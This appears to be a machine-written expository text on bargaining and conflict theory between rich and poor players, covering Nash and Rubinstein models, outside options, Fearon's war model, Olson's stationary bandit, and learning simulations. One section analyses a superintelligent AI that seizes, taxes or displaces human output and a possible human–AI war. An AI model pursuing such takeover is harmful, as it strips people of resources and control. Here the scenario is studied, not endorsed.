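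A very poor player may go hungry if bargaining fails. Jeong's *Bargaining and Wealth Accumulation* (2013) assumes that utility is linear except for an additional drop when a person has nothing to consume. That drop alone weakens the poor bargainer and strengthens the rich one. Suppose, for example, that a player with no savings will go hungry without a deal, and that hunger is as bad as losing 4 units. If the surplus is 10 units, the Nash solution gives this player 3 and a rich partner 7. The poor player could get 5 if they had enough savings to avoid hunger without a deal, which is a reason to save before bargaining.

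### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's solution leaves out the negotiation itself. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The game ends when a player accepts an offer. After a refusal, one round passes and the player who refused makes the next offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and its variants.

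The players settle because they are impatient. Each gives the next round a weight δ, as in a repeated game, but the weights can now differ. For example, a unit in the next round might be worth 0.99 units today to the rich player and 0.90 to the poor player, who needs the money sooner.

Let x be the rich player's share when the rich player makes the offer, and y the poor player's share when the poor player makes it. A poor player who refuses an offer can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y today. The rich player therefore offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, the poor player's offer leaves the rich player δ₁x, so 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

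x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With these weights, x is 0.10/0.109, or about 92 per cent, so the rich player gets about 9.2 of the 10 units and the poor player 0.8. The poor player accepts at once, so neither loses anything to delay, but the split depends on how much they would have lost by waiting.

Going first makes little difference. If the poor player makes the opening offer, the rich player still gets 91 per cent. If both had a δ of 0.99, whoever went first would get barely more than half.

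Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, unless money comes in units that are too large. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think this rarely matters, because people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, argues that poor people are usually less patient in negotiations because they are more eager to get their share quickly. One of Muthoo's examples is a person who has been unemployed for so long that they will accept almost any wage. Muthoo expects poor countries to get worse terms in trade talks for the same reason, so a trade agreement can make both countries richer while widening the gap between them.

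The cost of waiting can also depend on preparation. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with a warehouse full of finished goods.

Greater wealth doesn't always make waiting easier, however. In another version of the model, each player loses a fixed amount per round of haggling, such as the value of their time, and even a small difference between these losses decides the outcome. Suppose the rich player loses 0.2 units per round and the poor player loses 0.1. The poor player then gets at least 9.9 of the 10 units. If the poor player makes the first offer, they can take everything, because the rich player would only lose by prolonging the talks. If the rich player goes first, they can keep only the 0.1 that the poor player would lose by waiting.

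The danger that talks will collapse can also take the place of impatience. While two firms argue over the profits from a new technology, a third may invent something better. Suppose the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal has a small chance of ending the negotiation for good. As this chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, with a breakdown as the disagreement point. Players with 99 and 1 units and logarithmic utility again divide the 10 units into about 6.5 and 3.5. This version includes the risk that is missing from Nash's model, and this risk explains why the players' attitudes to risk affect the split.

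The effects of impatience and risk aversion are harder to separate when players have both. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* solves the alternating-offers game for a broad family of utility functions and finds that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff.

### Wealth and outside options

A rich player can live comfortably without a deal, but whether this is a strong bargaining position depends on what the player gets by walking away.

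Economists used to treat a player's outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. If the surplus is 10 and the rich player could get 4 from somebody else, the rich player would receive 4 plus half of the remaining 6, or 7 in total. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, contrast this with strategic bargaining, where an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the player would prefer to take it.

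The reason is that a threat to leave has to be credible. Suppose both players are equally and almost perfectly patient, so that without outside options each would get 5. A rich player who threatens to leave for 4 would be giving up 5, and the poor player can ignore the threat. If the rich player could get 7 elsewhere, the threat would be real and the poor player would have to match it, but would have no reason to offer more. The two approaches predict the following payoffs for the rich player:

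| Rich player's outside option | Outside option as disagreement point | Strategic bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 7 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton also ran an experiment, in which the strategic prediction performed well compared with the older one. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that this prediction assumes a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, as in face-to-face bargaining. If a player can instead make an offer over the telephone and hang up as soon as the other refuses, "this is my final offer" may be believable, and there are several equilibria.

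Wealth that a player already owns is not an outside option in this sense. A rich player who owns 99 units keeps them whether or not the players reach a deal, so leaving brings nothing extra. If the players are equally patient and have linear utility, they split a surplus of 10 equally, whether the rich player owns 99 units or 99 million. Wealth improves the rich player's terms only if it affects something else, such as patience, fear of failure or access to other partners.

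The case is less simple when the wealth itself goes into the venture, as it does when the 99-to-1 pair pools everything to make 160. If the rich player can use the 99 units during the talks, the disagreement point is 99 and 1, and the pair agrees on 129 and 31. But suppose the players can't use their endowments during the talks and can recover them only by leaving for good. The 99 units are now an outside option. Without it, equally patient players would split the 160 units into 80 and 80. Since 80 is less than 99, the rich player can credibly threaten to leave, and the poor player has to offer 99 but no more. The payoffs are then 99 and 61. The poor player gets almost twice as much as in the first case, only because the rich player's money is tied up during the talks.

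These conclusions apply to players who calculate. In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor describes simulations, developed with Justin Bruner, in which two social groups learn how to bargain with each other. Giving one group a higher income from other sources made that group more likely to end up with the larger share, even though its members kept that income however the bargaining went. So did giving it a better disagreement point or outside option. If bargaining customs develop this way, wealth may influence the terms even when it would make no difference to perfectly rational players.

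### When a small gain is not enough

A binding contract can guarantee that a very rich player gains from dealing with a very poor one, which gives the rich player a reason to sign even if the gain is a tiny fraction of their wealth. Someone with 99 units is better off signing a contract that leaves them with 99.01, and someone with a million units is better off signing one that leaves them with a million and five. The common argument that the rich player has little incentive to deal because the possible gain is so small is a serious problem in a repeated game without contracts, where the rich player may lose more by giving than the poor player can offer in return.

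Negotiating takes time, however, and rich people's time is often worth a lot of money. Suppose a deal would create a surplus of $1,000 but takes three hours to negotiate. If one person could otherwise earn $20 an hour and the other $500, they would give up $1,560 between them. That is more than the whole surplus, so no division could make both of them better off. Two people who could each earn $20 an hour would give up only $120, so both could gain from the same deal. The obstacle is the value of the rich person's time, so it would not arise if the rich person had nothing better to do.

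A deal can fail even when it is worth more than it costs to negotiate. If the rich person could earn $200 an hour, the three hours would cost the rich person $600 and the poor person $60, leaving $340 of the surplus. A split of $750 for the rich person and $250 for the poor person would benefit both. But they discuss the split only after spending the three hours, when the cost no longer affects what they agree on. If the rich person expects an equal split of $500 each, they won't come to the meeting. If the poor person had $150, they could solve this by paying it in advance.

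A rich player could save time by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In theory, the player making the offer gets nearly the whole surplus, although people in experiments often refuse very low offers. The offer is final only if the rich player is unable or unwilling to keep bargaining after a refusal. Binmore notes that announcing such a commitment is not enough, because something must enforce it.

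Deals also fail when the rich player can find a better partner. Suppose the rich player has time for only one project, which would create a surplus of 10 with one poor partner and 14 with another. Working with the first would rule out working with the second, so the first deal doesn't happen, although it would have benefited both sides if the second partner weren't available. If the rich player had time for both projects, they would have no reason to refuse either.

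Competition can also move the terms in the rich player's favour without preventing a deal. If the two projects would create surpluses of 10 and 9, the second partner could offer the rich player almost 9, and the first would have to match that. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that results with several bargainers depend heavily on details such as whether one side calls the others in turn or hears all their offers at once.

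The most serious obstacle for a very poor player may be having too little money to pay in advance or put up as security. Suppose the 99-to-1 pair agrees that the rich player will end up with 129 units and the poor player with 31, but no court will enforce the agreement. They pool everything, each receives 80, and the poor player owes the rich player 49. A self-interested poor player keeps the money, which leaves the rich player 19 units worse off. A deposit of 49 units would remove the temptation, but the poor player has only one unit.

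They could instead let the rich player collect all 160 units and owe the poor player 31, which puts much less at risk. If both care only about their average payoff, the poor player would risk one unit to gain 30, and would agree if the chance of payment was above about 3 per cent. When the poor player owed the money, the rich player risked 19 units to gain 30 and needed a chance of at least 39 per cent. The rich player would still need a reason to pay, such as a court, a reputation or the prospect of future deals.

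The average payoff may also be a bad guide for someone who could lose their last unit. When an agreement could leave a player worse off than no agreement, risk aversion doesn't necessarily weaken their bargaining position. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) finds that the more risk-averse player must then get better terms, as compensation for the risk. The poor player will refuse some risky contracts that a richer person would sign, but this doesn't make them powerful.

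Rich players can break their promises too. Ertürk's *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure* (2016) begins with an undocumented migrant worker whose employer refuses to pay the day's wages. The worker can't realistically go to court, and if workers expect this treatment, some useful work will never be done. Ertürk argues against the idea, familiar from the Coase theorem, that when bargaining is costless, people will reach a deal that maximises their total gain, however unequal their bargaining power.

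In Ertürk's model, two traders can share the costs of doing business or try to push them onto each other. Cooperation makes both better off than an even struggle would, but a powerful trader may do better still by shifting costs onto a weak one. Suppose cooperation would add 3 units to each trader's payoff, while the powerful trader could gain 5 by making the weak one lose 5. The powerful trader refuses to cooperate, and the pair misses out on a combined gain of 6. The weak trader stays as long as the alternatives are even worse.

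With a binding contract, the weak trader could offer 3 units in return for cooperation. The powerful trader would then gain 6 instead of 5, and the weak trader would break even instead of losing 5. Ertürk's example is therefore consistent with the claim that some contract benefits both sides at any level of inequality, but it shows how much that claim depends on enforcement. Threats of force, which conflict theory studies, can also make the weaker side worse off than having no dealings.

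### What the players don't know about each other

So far, each player has known how much a deal is worth to the other. When they don't, a mutually beneficial deal can fail even if contracts are binding and negotiating costs nothing.

Suppose a rich employer can earn 10 units from a day's work and makes one wage offer. Half of all workers would accept 2, and the other half have better alternatives and need at least 7. The employer can't tell which kind of worker is applying. An offer of 7 always succeeds and leaves the employer 3. An offer of 2 leaves 8 but succeeds only half the time, so it earns 4 on average. An employer who wants the highest average profit therefore offers 2, and half the time loses a deal that would have created a surplus of 3.

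Wealth can make this kind of failure more likely. With logarithmic utility, an employer who owns 99 units still gambles on the low offer, but one who owns a single unit offers 7 for a safe gain of 3. A rich bargainer's willingness to take risks helps them get better terms, but it can also cause deals to fail.

Further rounds of offers can rescue some of these deals, but the delay is wasteful. A worker can't convince the other side just by claiming to need 7, because every worker would claim that. Holding out is more convincing, since workers with poor alternatives lose more by waiting. Muthoo explains strikes in a similar way. A union doesn't know how much a firm is earning, and even a firm that could easily pay more has a reason to say it can't. A profitable firm loses more from each day without production, so a firm's willingness to sit through a strike is evidence that it can't pay more.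 The two sides may then settle on a wage they could have agreed to on the first day if the union had been able to see the accounts.

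## Conflict theory: when the stronger side can take instead of trade

When talks fail in Nash's bargaining model, the rich player keeps 99 units and the poor player keeps 1. This assumes that their property is secure. Without courts or police, the rich player could seize the poor player's single unit, and the poor player could try to seize some of the 99. Conflict theory studies players who can fight over output as well as produce and trade it. In its standard model, the poor player often gains when property is insecure.

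### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) set out to explain why poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) give the model's equations in *Economics of Conflict*.

Each player divides an endowment between production and fighting. A unit put into production becomes one unit of output. A unit put into fighting, such as weapons or guards, produces nothing but helps its owner claim a larger share of what both players have produced. If the rich player spends f_R on fighting and the poor player f_P, the rich player's share of the output is

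f_Rᵏ / (f_Rᵏ + f_Pᵏ)

and the poor player gets the rest. The share can also stand for the chance of winning everything, which makes no difference to players who care only about their average payoff. The exponent k is the *decisiveness* of fighting. A player who spends three times as much as the other gets three times as much of the output when k is 1, and nine times as much when k is 2.

Cooperation here means not fighting, and the players gain the units they would otherwise have spent on it. Players with 100 units between them produce 100 if neither fights, and they lose whatever they spend on fighting. Unlike in the linear public goods game, producing together creates no additional surplus.

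Suppose k is 1 and each player has 50 units. In equilibrium, each puts 25 into fighting, so together they produce 50 units and get 25 each. Another unit of fighting would raise a player's share of the output by about one percentage point, worth 0.5 units. But it would also reduce the output by one unit, and the player's half of that loss is 0.5 units, so the player gains nothing by fighting more.

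If the endowments are 70 and 30 instead, the players still spend 25 each and end up with 25 each. The rich player has lost 45 units and the poor player only 5, a result Hirshleifer called the *paradox of power*. The poor player has little output to lose by fighting and much of the rich player's to gain, so they put 83 per cent of their endowment into fighting, compared with the rich player's 36 per cent. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) found support for this pattern in the laboratory.

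High productivity can be a disadvantage too. Suppose both players have 50 units, but one can turn each unit into four units of output and the other into only one. The more productive player gives up more output for each unit they put into fighting, so they fight less. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations, the more productive player ends up with only a third of the total output.

### Fighting at 99 to 1

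When k is 1, the players end up equal only if the poor player starts with at least a third as much as the rich one. A player with a single unit can't put the 25 units needed for equality into fighting, so they put in their only unit and produce nothing. If the rich player puts f of their 99 units into fighting, they produce 99 − f and keep f/(f + 1) of it. They keep the most when f² + 2f = 99, so f is 9.

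The rich player therefore produces 90 units and keeps 81, and the poor player gets 9. The poor player ends up with nine times what they would have if property were secure, and the rich player ends up with 18 units less. The rich player could spend 49 units and keep 98 per cent of the output, but only 50 units of output would be left.

The result depends heavily on how decisive fighting is. In each case below, the poor player spends their whole unit on fighting:

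| Decisiveness k | Rich player spends | Rich player ends with | Poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 67.6 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 90.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 94.9 | 0.8 |

The poor player gains from insecure property when k is below about 3.6. Above that, fighting leaves them with less than the one unit they started with.

These figures also depend on the assumption that only the ratio of the players' spending matters, which makes even a tiny force valuable. A poor player with 0.01 units, facing a rich player with 99.99, would end up with 0.99 when k is 1. In another common version of the model, the difference in spending matters instead. If each unit by which a player outspends the other multiplies their odds of winning by about 2.7, the 99-to-1 pair end up with 92.5 and 1, so the poor player gains nothing. Better weapons also help the rich player. If k is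 1 but each unit the rich player spends counts as four, the poor player gets 4.7 units instead of 9. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how spending on real conflicts translates into victories, so it is hard to say how realistic the figure of 9 is.

### What a threat can buy

When k is 1, the 99-to-1 pair waste 10 of their 100 units by fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gives the rich player between 81 and 91 units and the poor player the rest. Splitting the 10 units saved equally, as the Nash solution does when utility is linear, gives the rich player 86 and the poor player 14.

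The poor player can't get nearly as much through reciprocity as by fighting. In the linear public goods game with a productivity of 1.6, they never end a round of stable cooperation with more than 4 units, because they can only withhold a contribution worth 0.8 units to the rich player. Fighting can leave the rich player 18 units worse off, with 9 spent on the fight and 9 taken by the poor player.

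The rich player, however, gets at most 91 units from this settlement, compared with at least 99 under reciprocity. They would prefer secure property and settle only because fighting would be worse. The poor player's advantage also shrinks as fighting becomes more decisive. When k is 2, the poor player can expect between 2.8 and 9.5 units from a settlement, and the lower end of that range is less than reciprocity can provide.

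### Why settlements fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when both sides could save the cost of a war by agreeing on its likely result in advance. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. Side A then expects p − c_A from fighting, and side B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

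p − c_A and p + c_B

In the 99-to-1 pair, the rich player has a 90 per cent chance of winning the 100 units at stake. The rich player spends 9 units on fighting and the poor player spends 1, so both would prefer a settlement that gives the rich player between 81 and 91 units. Fearon proves that such settlements always exist if war is costly, neither side enjoys gambling and the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Inequality changes which settlements are acceptable, but it can't by itself explain why the sides fail to reach one.

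One of Fearon's explanations for war is *private information*. If only the weaker side knows how much it would lose by fighting, the stronger side may make a low offer and accept the risk of war, just as an employer who doesn't know what wage workers would accept may offer too little and lose them.

As in wage talks, the weaker side can't prevent this with words alone. To be believed, it has to do something costly, such as mobilising troops. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought losing wars against much larger opponents to show that they are hard to subjugate.

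The stronger side may also misjudge its chances of winning. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

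Fearon's other main explanation is that the sides can't trust each other to keep an agreement. In repeated games, the threat of later retaliation makes promises credible. Fearon compares some conflicts to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead player can't retaliate with Tit-for-Tat, so a higher continuation probability doesn't help.

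The 99-to-1 pair have the same problem if they try to save the 10 units they spend on weapons. If the poor player disarms in return for a promise of 14 units, the rich player can then take everything, so the poor player would be foolish to disarm first. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that even players who expect to settle keep arming, partly because weapons improve their bargaining position. The pair may therefore avoid open fighting but still spend on weapons in every round, with 9 units coming from the rich player and 1 from the poor player.

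Patience makes cooperation easier in the linear public goods game, but it can make this armed peace less stable. Suppose the pair divide their output into 81 and 9 each round, but could instead fight a war that destroys half of one round's output. The winner eliminates the loser, receives both endowments from then on and no longer needs weapons. The rich player would lose 40.5 units on average in the round of the war, but would gain an average of 9 in every later round, because a 90 per cent chance of 100 units is worth 90 on average, compared with 81 under peace. The poor player would lose an average of 4.5 and then gain an average of 1 per round. Both therefore prefer war if δ is above about 0.82.

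Promises are also hard to believe when one side is growing stronger. Suppose two sides bargain over 100 units per round with a δ of 0.9. They are evenly matched now, but from the next round on, the rising side would win a war with probability 0.9. The winner of a war gets all 100 units in every round. A war would cost the declining side 50 units, so fighting now is worth 450 to it, which is half of a stream worth 1,000 minus the cost of war. Even if the rising side gives up all 100 units this round, it will later be strong enough to demand 95 per round. Peace is then worth only 145 to the declining side, so it attacks. A promise of better terms later would prevent the war if the declining side believed it, but the rising side would have no reason to keep it.

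A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that Fearon believes both sides wanted to avoid.

### A ruler with a lasting stake

Even people who can't fight back may keep part of what they produce, because a ruler who takes everything leaves them no reason to produce more.

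In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) contrasts a roving bandit, who takes whatever he finds and moves on, with a *stationary bandit*, who collects from the same people year after year and so gains when they produce more. Olson calls this stake in their output an *encompassing interest*. He got the idea of the stationary bandit from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

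Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most with a tax of 50 per cent, which takes 25 of the 50 units produced. At a higher rate, output falls so much that the ruler collects less. The ruler also gains by paying for irrigation, protection from bandits, or anything else that raises output by more than twice its cost, because half of the increase comes back in tax.

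This restraint depends on the ruler's time horizon. A ruler who seizes all 50 units after a harvest gains an extra 25 once, but loses 25 in every later year if the subjects then stop producing anything the ruler could take. In that case, seizing everything is better for the ruler if δ is below one half. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to lose power soon therefore behaves like a roving bandit, and that subjects have good reason to be sincere when they shout "long live the king". A promise not to confiscate property is never completely credible, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce it. Subjects who understand this will invest less, even if the ruler intends to keep the promise.

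Olson compares the ruler, a stationary bandit, to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. The ruler protects his subjects because they are valuable to him, not out of kindness, and he stops if they have no value. Olson adds that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to justify guarding them.

### AI systems far stronger than humans

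Some authors have applied these models to future artificial intelligence. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI system that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. For example, it might want human-owned zinc to make paperclips. Thompson asks when the system would benefit from not taking everything, and analyses four cases.

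In the first case, the system trades because humans can punish theft severely enough and are better off punishing it than putting up with it. In the second case, humans can't punish the system but can move some of their production to a rival system's territory, so a patient system takes less to keep them from leaving. Ertürk describes a similar limit on powerful traders, who can shift fewer costs onto weak traders when the weak can more easily find other partners.

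The third case is Olson's, with a system that humans can't escape. Let S be what it gains by taking everything now, s the smaller amount it could take in each later round, and T what it could collect in every round by taxing. It taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In the ruler example, S is 50, s is 0 and T is 25, so δ is again one half. Thompson expects such a system to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. In the second and third cases, however, the system gives nothing in return for what it gets. Humans avoid the worst outcome but still lose part of their output.

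In the fourth case, the system can deal with humans only once and has no lasting stake in their output, so it would steal any zinc they had already produced for sale. Humans therefore produce only enough for themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the system pays in advance. This gives them some bargaining power, because the system can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa. If buying the zinc would gain the system 10 and ignoring humans would gain it 8, it pays in advance as long as it values a gain in the next period at no less than 80 per cent of the same gain today.

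Humans might then take the payment and do nothing. In Thompson's model they keep their promise, because the system would otherwise seize what little they have. But the model leaves out the cost of the work. If producing the zinc costs humans more than the system could seize, they would do better to break the promise, and the system would have no reason to pay in advance.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model and is less optimistic. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so humans and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win. AI systems may also grow stronger quickly, which would make their promises hard to believe and give humans a reason to attack early. Agreements that let the systems improve themselves, or let humans switch them off, would shift the balance of power further.

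Goldstein limits this argument to systems with roughly human-level power. Bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the ants can't do them serious harm. Hirshleifer's model gives a similar result. When k is 1, fighting wastes 10 of 100 units if the endowments are 99 and 1, but only 1 unit if they are 99.99 and 0.01. The stronger side therefore has much less to gain from a settlement when the endowments are more unequal.

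The strongest objection to Thompson's argument is that the system might be able to replace what humans produce. Suppose humans use some land and energy to produce 50 units, of which the system takes 25. If the system could produce 40 units with the same land and energy, it would gain 15 by pushing the humans out. Being patient would only give it more reason to invest in replacing them. Rival systems would have no reason to compete for the humans' output, and the humans would gain no leverage by threatening to stop producing.

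Thompson's answer is *comparative advantage*. Even a system that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving simple work to them, because its time is more valuable elsewhere. But this doesn't show that the system would leave humans the land and energy they need to live. The system might also be able to build cheap machines to do the simple work instead.

Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient system could still cause great harm, for example through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. Humans would need to own something valuable to the system that it couldn't more easily make or take. Otherwise, their protection would depend on their ability to punish the system or make an attack use up a lot of its resources. Neither requires humans to be useful, but both are difficult against a far stronger opponent.

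## Simulations: whether learning players find their way to cooperation

Never giving is also an equilibrium of the linear public goods game, so players may never reach a cooperative one. Equilibrium theory doesn't explain how players would move from never giving to cooperating, or whether they would keep cooperating if they sometimes made mistakes. To study both questions, researchers simulate players who start with a bad strategy and a rule for finding better ones, and measure how often they cooperate over millions of steps.

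### How the simulated players learn

Hauser and colleagues designed a learning rule for unequal players, called *introspection dynamics*. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the players at random.
2. Draw an alternative strategy at random from all those available.
3. Calculate what that player would earn per round with the alternative, if the other player's strategy stayed the same.
4. Switch to the alternative with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))), where π is the player's current payoff and π′ the payoff from the alternative.

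The number β is the *strength of selection*. When it is 0, a player adopts an alternative with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever it earns. When it is very large, players almost never adopt an alternative that earns less. Hauser and colleagues mostly set β to 1,000, with payoffs measured as fractions of the total endowment. If the total is 100 units, a player then adopts an alternative that earns 0.1 units more with a probability of 73 per cent, and one that earns 1 unit more almost every time.

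Players who follow this rule respond more reliably to large differences in payoff than to small ones, which matters when one of them has very little. If r is 1.6, a poor player who gives away one unit for nothing loses 0.2 units, and would accept such a change 12 per cent of the time. A rich player who gives away 99 units loses 19.8, and would practically never accept that change.

The rule also assumes that players know exactly what an untried strategy would earn in the long run. Real people don't know this, although Wang and colleagues have fitted a learning model to human choices in similar games.

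### Strategies that survive mistakes

Most of these simulations use *memory-one* strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. If each player can give only everything or nothing, a round has four possible outcomes. A memory-one strategy specifies whether to give after each of them, so there are 16 strategies without any randomness. Four are especially important:

| Strategy | Both gave | Only this player gave | Only the other gave | Neither gave |
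|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Tit-for-Tat | give | keep | give | keep |
| Grim | give | keep | keep | keep |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | give | keep | keep | give |

*Win-Stay Lose-Shift* gets its name because a player repeats a choice that worked out well and changes one that didn't.

In the main two-player simulations, players do the opposite of what they intended once in every thousand decisions. Two Grim players would therefore cooperate for about 500 rounds on average before a slip ended their cooperation almost permanently. After a slip between two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players, both keep everything for one round and then start giving again.

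Win-Stay Lose-Shift returns to cooperation after one round without it, which weakens its threat against defectors. In a 50–50 pair with r at 1.6, a player who defects gains 10 units and then loses 30 in the next round, so the threat deters defection if δ is at least one third. In a 75–25 pair, the rich player gains 15 units by defecting and then loses only 5, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift can't deter the rich player, however patient. Grim can, because the loss of 5 units continues in every later round.

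Hauser and colleagues prove that Win-Stay Lose-Shift always requires a higher δ than Grim. When δ is close to 1, their conditions give these limits on the rich player's share of the endowment:

| Rich player's productivity | Poor player's productivity | Limit with Grim | Limit with Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 80% | 67% |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 93% | 87% |
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 73% | 58% |

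### Cooperation as the rich player's share grows

Hauser and colleagues simulated pairs of players, varying one player's share of the endowment from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Both players began by never giving. Each simulation lasted two million learning steps, and the players valued all future rounds equally.

Players usually escape from mutual defection through Tit-for-Tat. Against someone who never gives, Tit-for-Tat earns almost as much as never giving, so a player can switch to it by chance. Under the formula, a player with 50 units has about a 47 per cent chance of switching each time they consider Tit-for-Tat. The other player then gains by cooperating, and the pair soon move on to Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which handles mistakes better. Because players occasionally accept a worse strategy, no arrangement is permanent, so the researchers report how much the players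 cooperate on average.

When both players have a productivity of 1.6, cooperation is most common at an equal split and doesn't evolve when one player has almost all the endowment. A 99-to-1 pair would fail to sustain cooperation because of how the players learn. The rich player could drift into Tit-for-Tat, and the poor player would gain enormously by cooperating in response. But the rich player would then earn 80 units instead of 99, and would go back to defecting at the first opportunity.

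The 75–25 result is more surprising, because the simulated players mostly end up with strategies that defect even though full cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.75. In general, Hauser and colleagues found high rates of cooperation only where Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an equilibrium. For equally productive players who make mistakes, the practical limit on the rich player's share is therefore closer to two thirds than to the 80 per cent that equilibrium theory allows.

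If one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3, the joint payoff is highest when the more productive player has the larger endowment. The best split is close to the resilience-maximising one, which gives that player 69 per cent of the endowment.

Varying the expected number of rounds, the strength of selection or the error rate changed how much the players cooperated, but not which combinations of endowments and productivities did best.

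Hauser and colleagues also replaced memory-one strategies with *finite-state automata*. An automaton has internal states, each with its own contribution, and rules for moving between them in response to the other player. Its behavior can depend on much more than the last round. For example, it can keep cooperating after a single defection and defect only after two in a row. Cooperation became somewhat rarer, partly because a player who always defected now needed several small changes to reach Tit-for-Tat, but it still peaked at similar splits of the endowment.

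### Stability against output

When players differ in productivity, the endowment split that makes full cooperation most stable (resilience-maximising) usually differs from the one that produces the most (efficiency-maximising). Hübner, Staab and colleagues used introspection dynamics to find out which split learners do best with.

For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the joint payoff was highest when the more productive player had 79 per cent of the endowment. This is between the share that maximises resilience, 69 per cent, and the share that maximises efficiency, which is 93 per cent when δ is close to 1. At 93 per cent, full cooperation is only just an equilibrium with Grim, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift is no longer stable, so learners rarely reach the high output that full cooperation would produce.

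The best split depends on how noisy the environment is. As selection becomes stronger, players make fewer bad switches and the best split moves towards the efficiency-maximising one. In noisier settings, a more equal split tends to do better.

A few mistakes can help, however. For two equally productive players, the joint payoff was highest at an error rate of 1.9 per cent. Without mistakes, a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player can drift into giving unconditionally, since both strategies lead to the same behaviour while everyone cooperates. The other player can then exploit the unconditional giver. With occasional mistakes, giving unconditionally lowers a player's payoff straight away, because a Win-Stay Lose-Shift partner who defects by accident and goes unpunished will keep defecting.

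Hübner, Staab and colleagues also simulated three players with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The best split gave them 65, 35 and 0 per cent of the endowment. Even with this split, every 100 units of endowment produced a total payoff of about 173, compared with 228 under constant full cooperation, so the players achieved a little over half of the possible surplus.

### The small exchanges that the simulations leave out

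When initial endowments are split 99 to 1, equally productive players with r = 1.6 can sustain an exchange of one unit each, but not full cooperation. Hübner, Staab and colleagues' simulations can't produce this exchange because their players give either everything or nothing.

Hauser and colleagues ran versions in which players could also give half of their endowment, or one or two thirds of it. Cooperation still peaked at the same splits. But the smallest of these contributions, a third of the endowment, is 33 units for a player with 99, far more than a partner with one unit can repay. Even very patient players can sustain an exchange in which the rich player gives a third and the poor player gives everything only if the rich player holds at most about 92 per cent of the total endowment. Cooperation was therefore absent at more extreme splits partly because players could not choose smaller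 contributions.

Even if learners could make the small exchange, they might not find it. At 99 to 1, a version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift in which both players give one unit would be an equilibrium if δ is at least one third, because the rich player would gain 0.2 units by keeping their unit and lose 0.6 in the next round. But if the rich player stopped giving altogether, their average payoff would fall only from 99.6 to 99.4, because the poor player would give again every second round. With β at 1,000, the rich player would accept that loss 12 per cent of the time. In a 50–50 pair, the same change would lower a player's average payoff by 10 units, and the player would almost never make it. The exchange might therefore appear from time to time without lasting long, unless the rich player were sensitive to very small gains.

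### Learning by copying others

Many simulations use imitation instead of introspection, so players tend to copy whoever is earning more. This can mislead them even when they start with equal endowments. Suppose two players have 50 units each and r is 2.2, so each unit given returns 1.1 units to the giver. If only one player gives everything, the giver ends up with 55 units and the other with 105. An imitator would copy the player who gave nothing. An introspective player who had given nothing would notice that giving as well would raise their own payoff from 105 to 110.

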